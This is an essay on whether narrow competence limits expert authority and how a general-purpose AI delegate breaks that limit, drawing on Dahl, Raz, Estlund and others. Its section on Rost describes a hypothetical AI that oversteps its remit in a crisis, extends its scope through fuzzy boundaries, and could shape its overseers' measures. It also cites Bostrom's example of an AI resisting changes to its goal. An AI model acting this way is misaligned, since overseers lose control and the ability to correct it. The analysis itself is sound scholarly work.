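# Narrow human competence as a limit on expert authority

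## The argument and its terms

People hand decisions to experts every day. Patients take the tablets a doctor prescribes, parliaments let central banks set interest rates, and cities let engineers decide how thick a dam should be. Statutes and contracts limit the power that experts gain this way by setting out what they may decide. Narrow competence may also limit it, because someone who is very good at one kind of work is usually ordinary at most others. A heart surgeon who announced a plan for the national budget could expect few followers, even if her job description were loosely worded.

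This second limit is worth examining now because some AI systems may lack it. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark observe in *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) that the most competent AI systems in any one field are general systems, fairly competent in every field. The best models at mathematics and coding can also answer questions about Roman history, home cooking and medical diagnosis. A government that gives such a system one job cannot rely on the system's ignorance of other fields to keep it to that job.

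In this report, a domain is a field of questions or tasks that calls for its own body of knowledge and practice, such as cardiology or monetary policy. A delegate is a person, body or AI system that others have given the power to act or decide for them. Its remit is the set of matters it is supposed to handle. A remit can be wider than any single domain. Public health, for example, includes medicine, sewers and school meals. A general-purpose delegate is one that can do well in many or all domains, whatever its remit.

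Delegation also implies that people can take back the power they gave. The American political scientist Robert Dahl insisted on this in *Las armas nucleares* (Dahl 1985), a lecture he gave in Chile on nuclear weapons. He was arguing against guardianship, Plato's idea that a class of wise and virtuous experts should rule. In Dahl's view, guardians would not be delegates, because the people would have surrendered their authority for good and could recover it only by revolution.

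### The argument in five steps

The case for narrow competence as a limit on power runs as follows.

1. People defer to an expert because they believe the expert is competent in the matter at hand.
2. Any human being's competence covers one domain, or a few.
3. An expert who claims power outside that domain therefore lacks the ground on which people deferred.
4. People can tell when an expert has left the domain, and they then stop deferring.
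5. The power of experts therefore has a limit, even where the mandate is vague.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 are premises, and steps 3 and 5 are conclusions. Step 4 is easy to overlook, but step 5 does not follow without it, because people can defer to an expert even when they have no grounds for doing so.

Dahl (1998), in *On Democracy*, illustrates the first step with a visit to the doctor. A good physician may know better than you what illness you have, how it will run and whether any treatment exists, and you may reasonably follow the advice. But following it does not give the physician the power to decide whether you have the treatment. Dahl cited the adage that experts should be "on tap, not on top". *Harold Laski on Experts and Expertise*, from Administrative Law Matters, treats this as the key point of a 1931 essay by the British political theorist Harold Laski. On this view, people defer to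 experts because of what the experts know, and on the decisions where that knowledge applies. Philosophers disagree about how much further deference should extend.

Dahl supported the second step by arguing, in the 1985 lecture, that a high degree of knowledge now takes so much specialisation that a person who becomes expert in one thing is necessarily ignorant of others. He also proposed a test for anyone who claims to possess a master science of government. The claimant would explain what their policies would be in a dozen different areas, experts in each area would examine the answers, and the rest of us would judge the performance. Dahl was confident that the claim would fail. The economist Roger Koppl, quoted by the economics blog Cafe Hayek (2020), reached a similar conclusion from the division of knowledge: nobody can be a "meta-expert" standing above the lesser ones, because that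 person would have to know everything. Koppl's point is nearly true by definition and leaves open how narrow real people's competence is. Dahl's test is more useful because somebody could run it, including on an AI system.

The weakest premise is probably the fourth. On receiving the Nobel prize in economics, Friedrich Hayek complained in his *Banquet speech* (1974) that the prize gives an individual "an authority which in economics no man ought to possess". He thought this does little harm in the natural sciences, because a laureate there mainly influences fellow experts, who soon challenge him if he exceeds his competence. An economist mainly influences politicians, journalists, civil servants and the public. The press treats the laureate as competent on all problems of society, and he may come to believe it himself. Hayek half-seriously proposed that laureates swear an oath never to exceed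 the limits of their competence in public. If he was right, the limit depends on the audience, because colleagues enforce it but the lay audiences who usually grant political power often do not.

The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset went further, claiming in the passage reprinted as IWP Books' *The Learned Ignoramus* (2020) that specialisation itself produces the wish to dominate other fields. A specialist who has earned a sense of worth in one field, he argued, carries it into politics, art and the other sciences, where he is as ignorant as anyone. This does only limited damage to the argument, because the five steps concern what experts can credibly claim, however much more they may want. But if Ortega was right, overreach is common and the public has more of it to notice. Both men offered impressions and did not count how often experts overreach or get away with it.

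Legislators can safely draft laws loosely when all five steps hold. A law directing a board of physicians to "protect the health of the nation" would not need a clause forbidding the board to run the railways, because hardly anyone would follow its orders about railways.

### When the delegate is good at everything

Suppose a country appoints an AI system to keep its drinking water safe. This seemingly narrow job involves farming, because fertiliser and manure put nitrate into groundwater. It involves housing, because old pipes in people's homes put lead into tap water and new estates need sewers. It also involves taxation, because new pipes need funding and a levy on fertiliser might cut pollution at its source.

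A human chief engineer would find the same connections and might well propose a fertiliser levy. The finance ministry could object that she doesn't know how the levy would affect food prices, and it would usually be right. The question would then pass to people who do know, and her power would stay roughly the same. If her job were held instead by a system that forecasts food prices better than the ministry does, the ministry could still make that objection, but it would be false.

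The second premise, that competence covers only one or a few domains, fails. Step 3 fails with it, because people have the same grounds to defer to the system when it proposes a tax as when it proposes a filter. Step 5 then loses its support. The first premise survives but now works in the opposite direction. If people defer to competence and the delegate is competent everywhere, they have a reason to defer everywhere. People may be as alert as ever to experts who stray from their field, but this no longer limits deference because no subject is outside the delegate's field.

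A general-purpose delegate's authority may still be limited, even though narrow competence no longer supports that conclusion. Courts, budgets, elections and rival institutions could all confine such a delegate, as they confine human experts now, but they could not rely on its being ignorant outside one field.

The failure also comes in degrees. A system could know more about farming than the water authority's staff but less than the best agronomists. The agronomists would have grounds for refusing its advice on farming, but the authority would not. Large organisations have always been somewhat general, since a ministry can hire a lawyer, a chemist and an economist. But hiring costs money and appears in a budget, so others can see a ministry becoming competent in a new domain before it acts there. An AI system may already have that competence when it is introduced.

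In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) considers the extreme case of a system that substantially exceeds any human or human institution across a broad range of the domains that matter to government, but has authority over only one specified domain. Human institutions keep authority over everything else, can suspend or dissolve the arrangement, and must reauthorise it periodically. Rost describes three ways the arrangement's scope would still grow, and the water system can illustrate each.

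- Legislatures extend it by choice. Parliament sees that the water is clean and hands over fertiliser rules, then building permits near reservoirs. Every vote is lawful, and the ministries still end up with little to do.
- A crisis extends it without permission. During an outbreak of disease the system closes farms it has no authority over, the outbreak ends, and parliament approves the step afterwards.
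- The boundaries are fuzzy to begin with. A system that can trace every link between water, crops and housing can always cite coordination as a reason to take in more.

One traditional safeguard is subsidiarity, the principle that a higher body should take on only what lower bodies demonstrably cannot do. Rost notes that this test becomes trivial when applied to a delegate of this kind, because the delegate passes it for an ever-growing range of problems. The argument concerns a hypothetical system and assumes the superiority that starts the process. Rost also assumes throughout that the system is at least trying to fulfil its mandate, so the argument does not depend on bad intentions.

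Some objections to rule by experts never relied on narrow competence, so they survive too. Dahl held that governing requires ethical judgments and trade-offs between good ends, which no science settles, and that power corrupts those who hold it however much they know. He argued that even if an elite did know best, it would not follow that it could safely hold final authority. These objections bear on whether a general-purpose delegate ought to have wide power, but they do not limit power in practice the way ignorance used to.

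How much a country delegates depends on the form the AI takes as well as the number of domains. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools as four forms that a very capable AI might take. A tool differs from the others mainly in that it does not pursue goals, according to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 15*. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own in the world, in pursuit of objectives that may be long-range. In the water example, an oracle would tell officials which wells are likely to exceed the nitrate limit next spring, a genie would bring nitrate in one region below the limit and stop, and a sovereign would keep the water safe indefinitely, choosing its own next steps. Bostrom thought that genies and sovereigns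 differ only slightly and that each form could more or less emulate the others, so oracles, genies and sovereigns differ mainly in how often a human gets to decide something. People who must approve every step slow the system down, and they may miss a flaw in a plan too large for them to follow. An oracle leaves the most decisions to humans, but one that gives better answers than anyone else in every domain could come to shape farm and tax policy without taking any action itself.

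### Three substitutes for the lost limit

If ignorance no longer confines the delegate, something else has to. There are three main candidates.

A written mandate sets out the delegate's remit in a statute, a charter or an operator's instructions to an AI system, and depends on the delegate to follow it. The water system's mandate might read "keep drinking water safe, and leave farm, housing and tax policy to the ministries". The finance ministry can no longer object to the fertiliser levy by saying that the system lacks knowledge, but it can now say that the levy is not the system's to decide. That objection is effective only if the system complies with its mandate or someone can make it comply. Rost considers the growth of scope a hard but tractable problem of institutional design, and proposes boundaries that an independent body can review and enforce. The mandate is also hard to word,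 since one that bars the system from farming policy altogether may also bar it from dealing with nitrate.

An access restriction is an externally enforced limit on the tools, data or powers a delegate can use. The water system might read sensors and adjust chlorine doses but have no connection to tax records and no authority to issue orders to farmers. The limit holds whether or not the system follows its instructions. However, the system could still persuade someone who has the missing access. The people who imposed the limit can also lift it, much as the legislatures in Rost's first mechanism choose to extend the system's scope.

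A capability restriction works because the delegate lacks the skill or knowledge to act outside its remit. This is the closest match to what narrow human competence provided, since an AI system that managed water without knowledge of taxation would be in the chief engineer's position. In people the restriction is a by-product of how long it takes to learn anything well, but in AI systems somebody has to build it, and Michaud and colleagues found two obstacles to doing so. One is that a narrow skill may require broad training. They trained neural networks on an artificial task in which a hard problem combined four easier ones. Of the 40 networks whose training data included the easier problems, 27 learned the hard one, compared with none of the 40 trained on the hard problem alone. The other obstacle is that a network often spreads a skill across many of its parts, which makes it difficult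 to remove one skill cleanly while keeping another. The researchers call their task fairly contrived, and they note that self-driving cars work without broad training on text, so the obstacles need not arise in every domain. A further concern is that a system without knowledge of farming might be bad at managing drinking water.

### What kind of evidence bears on each step

The first premise combines two claims, that competence is a good reason to defer to an expert and that it is what leads people to defer. Philosophical argument can address the first claim, including how far people should defer, but only experiments can show whether people respond to competence or to rank and fame. Researchers can keep an expert's credentials fixed, change the topic, and see whether listeners adjust how much they defer. This also tests the fourth premise, that people notice when an expert has left the domain.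 For AI systems, the matching question is whether people who have seen a system do well at one task go on to trust it at another. Such experiments isolate causes well, but the stakes are usually small and the encounters short.

Testing the second premise requires measurement. Test scores can show how closely skill in one domain correlates with skill in another, among people and among AI systems. The careers of managers who changed industries provide a rougher check in a setting where real money is at stake, but firms choose whom they hire, so these managers may not be typical.

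Court rulings and the histories of expert bodies bear on the final conclusion, that expert power has a limit even under a vague mandate. If a narrow body took on authority over large new areas with public consent, that would be strong evidence against the conclusion. A body that stayed within its field would be only weak evidence for it, because courts, budgets and rivals were also acting on that body, and historians can rarely tell which of them kept it there.

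Researchers can test the three substitutes directly. They can give an AI system written instructions, cut off its access or remove a skill, and then count its out-of-scope actions (those its instructions did not authorise). The results hold for the systems tested, but a more capable successor may behave differently.

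## Philosophers on how far deference to experts reaches

The argument from narrow competence starts from the claim that people defer to experts because experts are competent. Philosophers have asked when, and on which matters, competence is a good reason to defer. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave perhaps the most influential answer. On his account, a person has authority only over particular people on particular matters, and has to qualify for it each time.

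### Raz's service conception

Obeying an authority means doing what someone else has decided, sometimes against your own judgment, and it is not obvious how that could be reasonable. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz (2006) revised and defended a solution he had offered many years earlier, the service conception of authority. On this view, authorities exist to serve the people under them by helping them do what they already have reason to do.

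The main part of the conception is the normal justification thesis, which says that one person normally has authority over another if the second would act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following the first person's directives than by deciding alone. For example, a patient already has reason to get well. If she would choose the right tablets more often by following her doctor than by reading leaflets, the doctor has authority over her on tablets. His directives must also be based on her own reasons, so a doctor who prescribed whatever earned him the best commission would not qualify, however much he knew.

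Raz also held that an authority's directive pre-empts some of the reasons it rests on, meaning that it replaces them instead of being weighed alongside them. He illustrated this with two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator, who weighs the considerations on both sides and rules. If the loser then weighs the same considerations again, counting the ruling as one more, the arbitration was pointless. Pre-emption still allows people to reject a clear mistake. For example, if exactly one of the numbers added is a fraction and the sum is a whole number, anyone can see that the sum is wrong without redoing the addition.

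Authority of this kind varies with the person and the subject. A government may have authority over most citizens on the safety of drugs but none over an expert pharmacologist, who would do no better by following its rules than by using her own knowledge. She may still have good reason to follow its rules on aircraft maintenance. Raz accepted the awkward result that governments claim more authority than they have. Ehrenberg argues that this view makes an authority's legitimacy depend on a kind of competence. He applies the idea to doctors whose government directs them to do something that may breach their oath, and treats the case as a conflict between medical expertise and the expertise of those who govern.

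An authority can be competent because people obey it, even if it knows no more than they do. Drivers have reason to avoid head-on crashes, so they do better by following the legislature's rule about which side of the road to use. Legislators know no more about driving than anyone else, but other drivers will follow their rule too. A much better-informed body that nobody obeyed could not coordinate drivers.

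The philosopher Stephen Darwall objected that someone can satisfy Raz's thesis and still have no right to give orders. Suppose a man would manage his savings best by following a financial expert's instructions exactly. He may be foolish to ignore her, but she has no right to demand that he obey. Raz also held that satisfying the thesis does not by itself establish authority, although he did not rest his reply to Darwall on that point. Darwall's objection separates a good reason to follow an expert from the expert's right to command, much as Dahl separated the physician's advice from the decision about treatment.

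### Whom to believe

Raz was mainly concerned with what people should do. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski applied the structure of his account to what people should believe. On her view, another person's belief has authority for me if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what she believes than by working it out myself. Her belief then replaces my own reasons on the question. Jennifer Lackey has objected that people who set aside their own reasons in this way have little left to help them notice when an authority says something outrageous. Both sides can agree that an expert's word should count for more where the expert is more reliable, so how much to defer again depends on the subject.

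A novice still has to find out who is reliable. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) considered a novice who cannot judge a question herself and hears two apparent experts disagree about it. He identified five kinds of evidence she can use, some of which depend more closely on the domain than others.

- The experts' arguments. She may not follow the technical claims, but she can notice who answers objections and who avoids them. This evidence depends only loosely on the domain, since a practised debater can sound convincing on most subjects.
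- Agreement from other experts. This depends on the domain, because the people whose agreement matters are those who know the subject. Their numbers mean little if they are only repeating what a leader said.
- Appraisals of the experts by people qualified to judge them, including degrees and licences. A medical licence is evidence of competence in medicine and of little else.
- Interests and biases. These follow the question more than the domain. A doctor who owns shares in a vitamin company has a motive to mislead patients about vitamins but not about broken legs.
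- Track records. This evidence depends heavily on the domain, and Goldman thought it might be the novice's best. A novice cannot predict an eclipse, but she can look up on the day and see whether the astronomer was right.

When a chemist starts advising on medicine, his record, his degrees and the respect of his colleagues are little useful evidence of his competence, because they all concern chemistry. His skill in argument still applies, but it is among the easier things to fake.

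The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* recommends that policymakers ask five very similar questions. It argues that people who lack the technical knowledge to judge a claim have to rely on everyday social judgment to decide whom to believe. Even that takes some knowledge. To tell whether a surgeon's record is good, for example, a novice needs to know how ill the patients were, and she may have to ask another expert.

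### Trespassers and neighbours

Linus Pauling won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry and then the Nobel Peace Prize for his campaign against atomic weapons. He later claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. Researchers tested the treatment and found that it did not have the promised effects. Pauling accused the medical establishment of fraud and careless science.

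Ballantyne (2019), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, uses Pauling as a leading example of an epistemic trespasser, someone competent in one domain who passes judgment in another where they lack competence. Ballantyne holds that expertise requires enough of a domain's evidence and enough skill to interpret it well. A trespasser may lack either or both, and can then reach the truth only by luck. Ballantyne objects to trespassers' confident opinions, but not to people looking into questions outside their domain.

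Goldman's tests would have given a novice good reasons to doubt Pauling about vitamin C. His prizes were for other work, medical experts disagreed with him, and he had no comparable record in treating disease. He also had a conflict of interest, since Ballantyne reports that makers of vitamin C tablets funded his campaign and made fortunes from the sales. Pauling still found an audience, but it would take experiments, not a single famous case, to establish whether audiences usually discount experts outside their domain.

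The complaint dates back to Plato's *Apology*, where Socrates describes testing Athenians who had a reputation for wisdom. The craftsmen knew things he did not, but because they were good at their crafts, they also thought themselves wise about the most important matters (22d–e). Socrates concluded that this error overshadowed the wisdom they had. The story supports the idea that competence is narrow, and it also suggests that competent people are poor at seeing where their competence ends. Ballantyne links this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, a finding in psychology that people who know little about a subject also tend to misjudge how little they know, because recognising a good answer takes the same knowledge as giving one.

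Trespassing is harder to avoid when a question belongs to several domains. Ballantyne calls such questions hybridized. Explaining the mass extinction that ended the Cretaceous period, for example, requires palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. An expert in one of these fields who answers confidently, knowing that the others matter, has a reason to become less confident. Ballantyne considers three defences the expert might offer.

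An expert who judges a question outside her field might say that the other domain contains nothing relevant. That is a fair reason to ignore astrology, but she would usually have to learn a lot about a domain before she could dismiss it. She might say that her own evidence settles the matter, but then it is odd that informed people still disagree. Or she might say that her skills carry over. Ballantyne expects this to be one of the most common defences, and he tests it against research on how people transfer what they learn.

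In one experiment, schoolboys in Cincinnati shot at a target under water. Those who had first heard an explanation of how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the depth, but the new task was very similar to the old one. In another study, professional historians interpreted conflicting documents about a battle in the American Revolution better than school pupils did, even when the historians worked on other countries, but specialists in American history did best. Skills often fail to transfer when the tasks are less alike. Children in Brazil who could do sums while selling corn and peanuts in the street could not solve similar problems on paper at school. People also apply skills where they don't belong. When researchers told pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three quarters answered with a number. Most of these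 studies tested children on short tasks, so they are only modest evidence about senior scientists. But they are reason enough to expect evidence from an expert who claims that her skills transfer, and Ballantyne thinks she can rarely provide it without a track record in the new domain.

He therefore advises experts to learn the other domain or keep to narrower questions within their own. They can also work with a colleague from the other domain who tests their answer, which he compares to having a right of way across someone else's land. Since nobody can become an expert on every hybridized question, he thinks some kind of collaboration is necessary.

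The philosopher Jamie Carlin Watson, who also advises hospitals on ethics, replies that experts are justified in crossing into another domain more often than this allows. He objects to treating every crossing as suspicious until the expert has excused it. For example, an oncologist might recommend a bone marrow transplant for a patient whose doctor is a haematologist, a specialist in blood. The haematologist might reject the advice because he sees that the patient cannot absorb enough nutrition to survive the procedure. He knows less about cancer than the oncologist, but enough about medicine and this patient to overrule her responsibly.

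Watson compares experts in overlapping domains to neighbouring farmers, who may walk onto each other's land without raising alarm. An expert's authority in a neighbouring domain depends on how far their existing competence applies there. A hospital lawyer who helped write the legal definition of brain death into policy can speak with authority on that definition, but not on how to set a ventilator. Watson cites studies in which teamwork across specialties cut medical errors by around 20%. The studies measure teamwork as a whole, including work members do within their own specialties, so they do not isolate the benefit of crossing between specialties. *Friend or Foe?* (2024) goes further in defending trespassers, arguing that some important scientific discoveries would have been impossible without them.

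Watson's account seems the more accurate picture of how experts work together, and it changes the third step of the argument from narrow competence. The grounds for deferring to an expert weaken gradually with distance from her domain, rather than ending at its border. A chief engineer at a water company can say something useful about farm drainage, less about farm prices and very little about income tax. This still limits her power, because most of what a government does is far from any one person's training. But on a wide range of subjects near her domain, critics have to show that she has gone too far from it, not just that she has left it.

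### A doctor and an AI system

The following invented figures illustrate deference to a delegate whose competence extends to distant fields. Suppose that a layperson answers 60% of yes-or-no questions correctly in both medicine and tax law. Her doctor is right 90% of the time on medicine and 60% on tax law, and an AI system is right 95% of the time on both. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, so an error by one doesn't make an error by another more or less likely.

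Some questions belong to both domains. Where medical equipment qualifies for tax relief, a heart patient who wants to deduct the cost of a home lift may need to know whether her condition requires one and whether the law covers it. The last row of the table gives the chance of getting both parts right.

| Question | Layperson alone | Following the doctor | Following the AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
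| Medicine | 60% | 90% | 95% |
| Tax law | 60% | 60% | 95% |
| Both parts of the lift question | 36% | 54% | 90% |

The layperson scores 30 percentage points higher on medical questions by following her doctor, so the doctor qualifies as an authority under Raz's thesis. The example also helps to explain pre-emption. The two disagree on 42% of the questions. The doctor is right and the layperson wrong on 36%, and the reverse is true on only 6%. If the layperson overruled the doctor in one out of five disagreements, chosen at random, her score would fall from 90% to 84%.

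On tax law, the patient gains nothing by following the doctor, because they disagree on 48% of questions and each is right in half of those cases. Under the thesis, the doctor has no authority here, even if his contract appoints him to advise on "anything affecting the patient's welfare". His narrow competence limits his authority even if the contract is not carefully drafted.

The same reasoning does not limit the AI system to one domain. The layperson gains 35 points by following it on medicine and 35 on tax law, and would gain as much in any other domain with the same figures. The system also qualifies as an authority over the doctor on medicine, because its 95% is higher than his 90%. Moving from medicine to tax law does not make it a trespasser in Ballantyne's sense, because a trespasser lacks competence in the new domain.

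The lift question shows a further change: human experts need one another for questions like this, which gives each of them some power over the others, while the AI system can answer alone. The doctor could team up with a tax adviser who is right 90% of the time on tax law, and together they would get both parts right 81% of the time, far better than either could alone. The AI system gets both parts right 90% of the time by itself. Its chance of getting every part right falls as the number of domains grows, to 60% on a question with ten independent parts, but ten specialists who were each right 90% of the time would manage only 35%.

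The system's authority still has limits. A tax adviser who is right 97% of the time would not be subject to its authority on tax law, and her clients would do better to follow her than the system. The system could also be weak on some topics despite a high average. If one tax question in ten concerned foreign trusts, it could get half of those wrong and every other question right and still average 95%. A layperson who was right on 60% of trust questions would do better to ignore it on trusts, provided she knew about the weakness. In a system that does well on average in every subject, this unevenness within a subject is the closest thing to narrow competence still available to the thesis.

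The doctor's 90% may be too high. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites evidence that experts judging under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be right than novices, and that they are prone to much the same biases. If the true figure in some branch of medicine were 62%, the doctor would have hardly any authority there, because under the thesis authority depends on reliability, and credentials count only as evidence of it. Somebody would also have to establish the system's 95% separately in each domain.

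An accurate system does not necessarily serve the people it directs, either. A system that a tax office built to maximise revenue might be almost perfectly accurate about the law and still direct people to pay more than they owe. It would fail the thesis because its directives would not rest on the taxpayer's own reasons. This is a real restriction on whom the system serves, but a system that served the taxpayer and was good at everything would pass.

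### Matters people should settle for themselves

Under what Raz called the independence condition, even an authority with better judgment is legitimate only on matters where it is better to act on the right reasons than to decide for oneself. Choosing whom to marry is a natural example of a choice that fails this condition. Even if a matchmaker would choose better, a marriage that someone else has chosen lacks part of what makes marriage worth having. Choices of friends, religion and career plausibly fail it too. The condition does not depend on the delegate's ignorance, so it applies even to a delegate that is competent everywhere.

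Whether a layperson should defer depends partly on the value of deciding for oneself. Give a right answer the value 1 and a wrong one 0, and let *v* be the extra value of making the choice oneself. A layperson who is right with probability 0.6 can expect 0.6 + *v* if she decides alone, and *r* if she follows a delegate who is right with probability *r*. She should decide alone whenever *v* is greater than *r* − 0.6. That threshold is 0.30 for the doctor, who is right about medicine with probability 0.90, and only slightly higher, 0.35, for the AI system, which is right with probability 0.95.

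The difference is much larger on tax law. The doctor is no better at it than she is, so any positive *v* is enough reason for her to keep the decision, but *v* again has to exceed 0.35 for her to keep it from the system. While advisers were ignorant outside their own domain, people had good reason to keep many choices they cared about only mildly, because they would have gained nothing by handing them over. With a general-purpose delegate available, they lose something by keeping each of those choices. If the delegate were perfect, they would have reason to keep only those with a *v* above 0.40.

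Raz did not present the condition as a calculation, and he doubted that all values can be compared on one scale. If deciding for oneself about marriage or religion cannot be traded against accuracy, those matters stay protected however capable the delegate becomes. But the protected area would still be mainly private life, since few people think setting their own limit for nitrate in tap water matters more than setting it correctly.

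A whole people might value governing itself, as a colony may prefer its own mediocre government to a foreign power's good one. Extending the condition to peoples would protect much more. It would also need some care, since many democracies hand interest rates to central banks and drug licensing to agencies, and seem content to put accuracy first on those matters. (David Estlund's argument about authority over ends offers separate grounds for refusing to let the most competent rule.)

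The condition also restricts only authority. Someone who asks an AI system whom to marry and takes its advice has made that choice herself, and the condition doesn't stop her. If enough people did the same, the system could have great influence over matters on which it had no authority.

Somebody must also decide which choices the condition covers, that is, which ones people should make for themselves. Suppose the AI system is better than people at this too, and is right 95% of the time. Raz's thesis then seems to give it authority over the limits of its own authority. People could reply that they should set these limits themselves, but they would need a reason for that claim, and the system may be better at assessing reasons.

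A more promising reply starts from how anyone would know that the 95% was true. Raz held that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about who has legitimate authority over them, because otherwise following an authority would improve their decisions only by luck. On medicine they can check a track record by seeing whether patients recover. But no later event shows whether choosing one's own career matters more than choosing it well, so a track record, Goldman's best kind of evidence, is missing, and the people best placed to judge disagree. People would therefore have no good grounds for letting a system draw the boundary, even if it happened to draw it well. This protection depends on people continuing to insist on such evidence, and a long run of success on medicine and tax law might persuade them to stop.

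## Philosophers on whether skill at means gives authority over ends

People can usually check whether a delegate reached a target they set, but it is much harder to check whether it would choose good targets. They might therefore confine a delegate that is good at everything by letting it choose the means while they choose the ends. A country could tell its AI system to halve the nitrate in its groundwater and take the system's advice on how to do it, while parliament decided how large a rise in food prices to accept for cleaner water. This rule would apply in every domain, so it wouldn't depend on the delegate being ignorant of any of them.

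The rule holds only if instrumental competence, meaning skill at finding and carrying out the means to a given end, gives a delegate no authority over ends. People must also be able to tell a choice of means from a choice of ends.

### Plato's assembly and Plato's ship

In the *Protagoras* (in *The Complete Plato*), Socrates says that the Athenian assembly called in builders to advise on buildings and shipwrights to advise on ships. If anyone without the skill offered advice, the assembly laughed and shouted at him, however rich, handsome or well-born he was, until he gave up or the constables removed him. But anyone could speak on affairs of state, and nobody objected that the speaker had no training (319b–d).

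Athenians let everyone speak on policy, and Socrates takes this as a sign that they think nobody can teach political virtue. Plato has the teacher Protagoras reply that everyone speaks because everyone has some competence in policy. He argues that a city can manage with a few carpenters but cannot exist unless all its citizens share in justice and temperance. People also get angry with the unjust, but not with those who are naturally small or weak, so they must believe that justice comes from study and practice. On this view, a shipwright has no special standing on whether to go to war, because he and the cobbler share the ability that matters.

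Plato's *Republic* contains the opposite picture, in which ruling is a skill that most citizens lack (488a–489a). A ship's owner is big and strong but a little deaf, short-sighted and ignorant of sailing. The sailors quarrel over who should steer, though none of them has learned navigation and they insist that nobody can teach it. They drug the owner, seize the ship and feast on its stores. They call the one man who has studied the stars and winds a useless stargazer.

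The British philosopher Renford Bambrough objected in *Plato's Political Analogies* (1956) that a navigator's skill lies in reaching a port that someone else has chosen, so knowing the stars does not qualify him to tell the passengers where to go. Plato had made a similar point in the *Gorgias* (511d–512b), where Socrates remarks that a pilot doesn't boast after a safe voyage because he cannot tell which of his passengers are better off for not having drowned. So Plato saw knowledge of ends as separate from skill at means. He thought philosophers could acquire it by long study of what is good, and that this was why they should rule.

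### Which of Dahl's objections depend on human limits

Plato's guardians would need much more than a navigator's skill. Dahl listed moral knowledge of the public good, instrumental knowledge of how to reach it, and virtue, meaning the ability and will to pursue it. He doubted that any group of people had all three. Since a superintelligent system might appear to meet demands that no human elite could, Rost asks whether such doubts rest on human limitations or on features of government itself, and the answer depends on the objection.

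The objection from specialisation is the most vulnerable, because a system that passed Dahl's test on a dozen areas of policy would refute it.

Dahl's objection about moral knowledge depends on whether moral questions have correct answers that reasoning can find. He denied that anyone had shown moral judgments to be true in the way that scientific findings are. A superhuman delegate cannot know the correct answers if there are none, but if they exist and reasoning can find them, a better reasoner would probably find more of them.

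Dahl also stressed that policies involve risks and trade-offs. Suppose one plan for a reservoir is certain to make 100 people ill, while another has a 1% chance of making 8,000 people ill and otherwise harms nobody. The second plan has fewer expected cases (80), but a town could reasonably prefer the first. Better forecasting would make these figures more accurate, but the town would still have to decide how much to fear a disaster.

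The objection from virtue still applies to machines, but in a different form. Dahl worried that power corrupts, a human failing that a machine might not share. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that an artificial mind need not have human motives. Its highest goal could be to serve humanity, with no wish to rebel, or to make as many paperclips as possible, in which case it would resist any attempt to change that goal. The concern is then whether the designers gave the system good goals, and Bostrom warned that they might build it to serve only themselves.

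Shaveko (2024), in *The democracy and substantive justice*, criticises two of Dahl's objections that would apply even to rulers who knew the moral truth. One is that they might not act on it unless the people controlled them, and the other is that only the people can decide who counts as an elite. Shaveko stresses that governing takes virtues and competencies that some people inevitably have more of than others. Dahl could accept that and still ask how people would pick out the better rulers and keep them honest. Both tasks get harder as the gap in ability grows. Rost points out that a system far more capable than its overseers could anticipate and shape the measures they used to judge it.

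The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit makes the objection that depends least on the ruler's qualities. He defines freedom as non-domination, meaning that nobody has the power to interfere in your life at will, whether or not they use it. A slave with a kind master is therefore still unfree. Rost concludes that even a perfectly benevolent superintelligent governor would dominate citizens who could not effectively contest its decisions, and thinks better institutions alone would not solve this. Dahl (1989), in *Democracy and its critics*, also valued democracy because people develop by taking responsibility for their own laws. Neither reason weakens as the delegate improves, though a country might still decide that clean water or cheap medicine matters more.

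### From expert to boss

Most of these objections question whether the rulers would know enough or could be trusted. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2008) is willing to grant both. He divides the case for epistocracy, or rule by those who know best, into three claims.

1. There are correct standards for judging political decisions, and they do not depend on the procedure that produced the decision.
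2. Some people, relatively few, know these standards better than others do.
3. Their better knowledge justifies giving them political authority over everyone else.

Estlund thinks the first claim is hard to deny. Civil rights campaigners believe that some laws are unjust even if a legislature passed them properly, and that belief would make no sense without independent standards. The second claim is also hard to deny, because it requires only that some people know more than others, not that anyone is infallible. He therefore rejects the third. He defines authority as the moral power to obligate people by commanding them. He uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for inferring that power directly from superior knowledge, and he replies to the inference, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

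A doctor's right to treat patients comes mainly from their consent, which makes it easy to miss the gap between expertise and authority. Most citizens have never consented to their government. If superior knowledge could replace consent, whoever was right about religion would be entitled to rule. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), Estlund observed that people would then have to decide whether Catholicism was true to know whether Catholics had a right to govern. If Catholics were powerful enough, only they would have to decide. The same objection applies to rule by economists.

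Estlund proposes a different test.

1. Nobody has authority over another person without a justification that all qualified points of view could accept.
2. Some points of view are not qualified, such as the belief that one's own race should rule the others. Many mistaken views are qualified all the same.
3. Whenever someone claims that particular people are wiser about politics than the rest, at least one qualified point of view will reject the claim.
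4. Such a claim therefore cannot justify authority, even if it is true.

An atheist can be mistaken about God and still have a qualified objection to laws that rest on the pope's knowledge of God's will.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, which Estlund called a conjecture. The step seems more plausible for ends than for means. If a system's nitrate forecasts had come true for ten years, a reasonable person might have no grounds left for denying that it forecasts better than the ministry. The same record would give her much less reason to accept how it weighs farmers' incomes against infants' health.

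Qualified people might object to democracy too, and Mulligan argues that such objections would be fatal to it and to every other plausible form of government. Estlund replies that unequal voting carries an extra burden. People who lose a vote under majority rule may win the next one, but under epistocracy the same people are formally subject to the same rulers permanently, as every citizen would be under an AI ruler.

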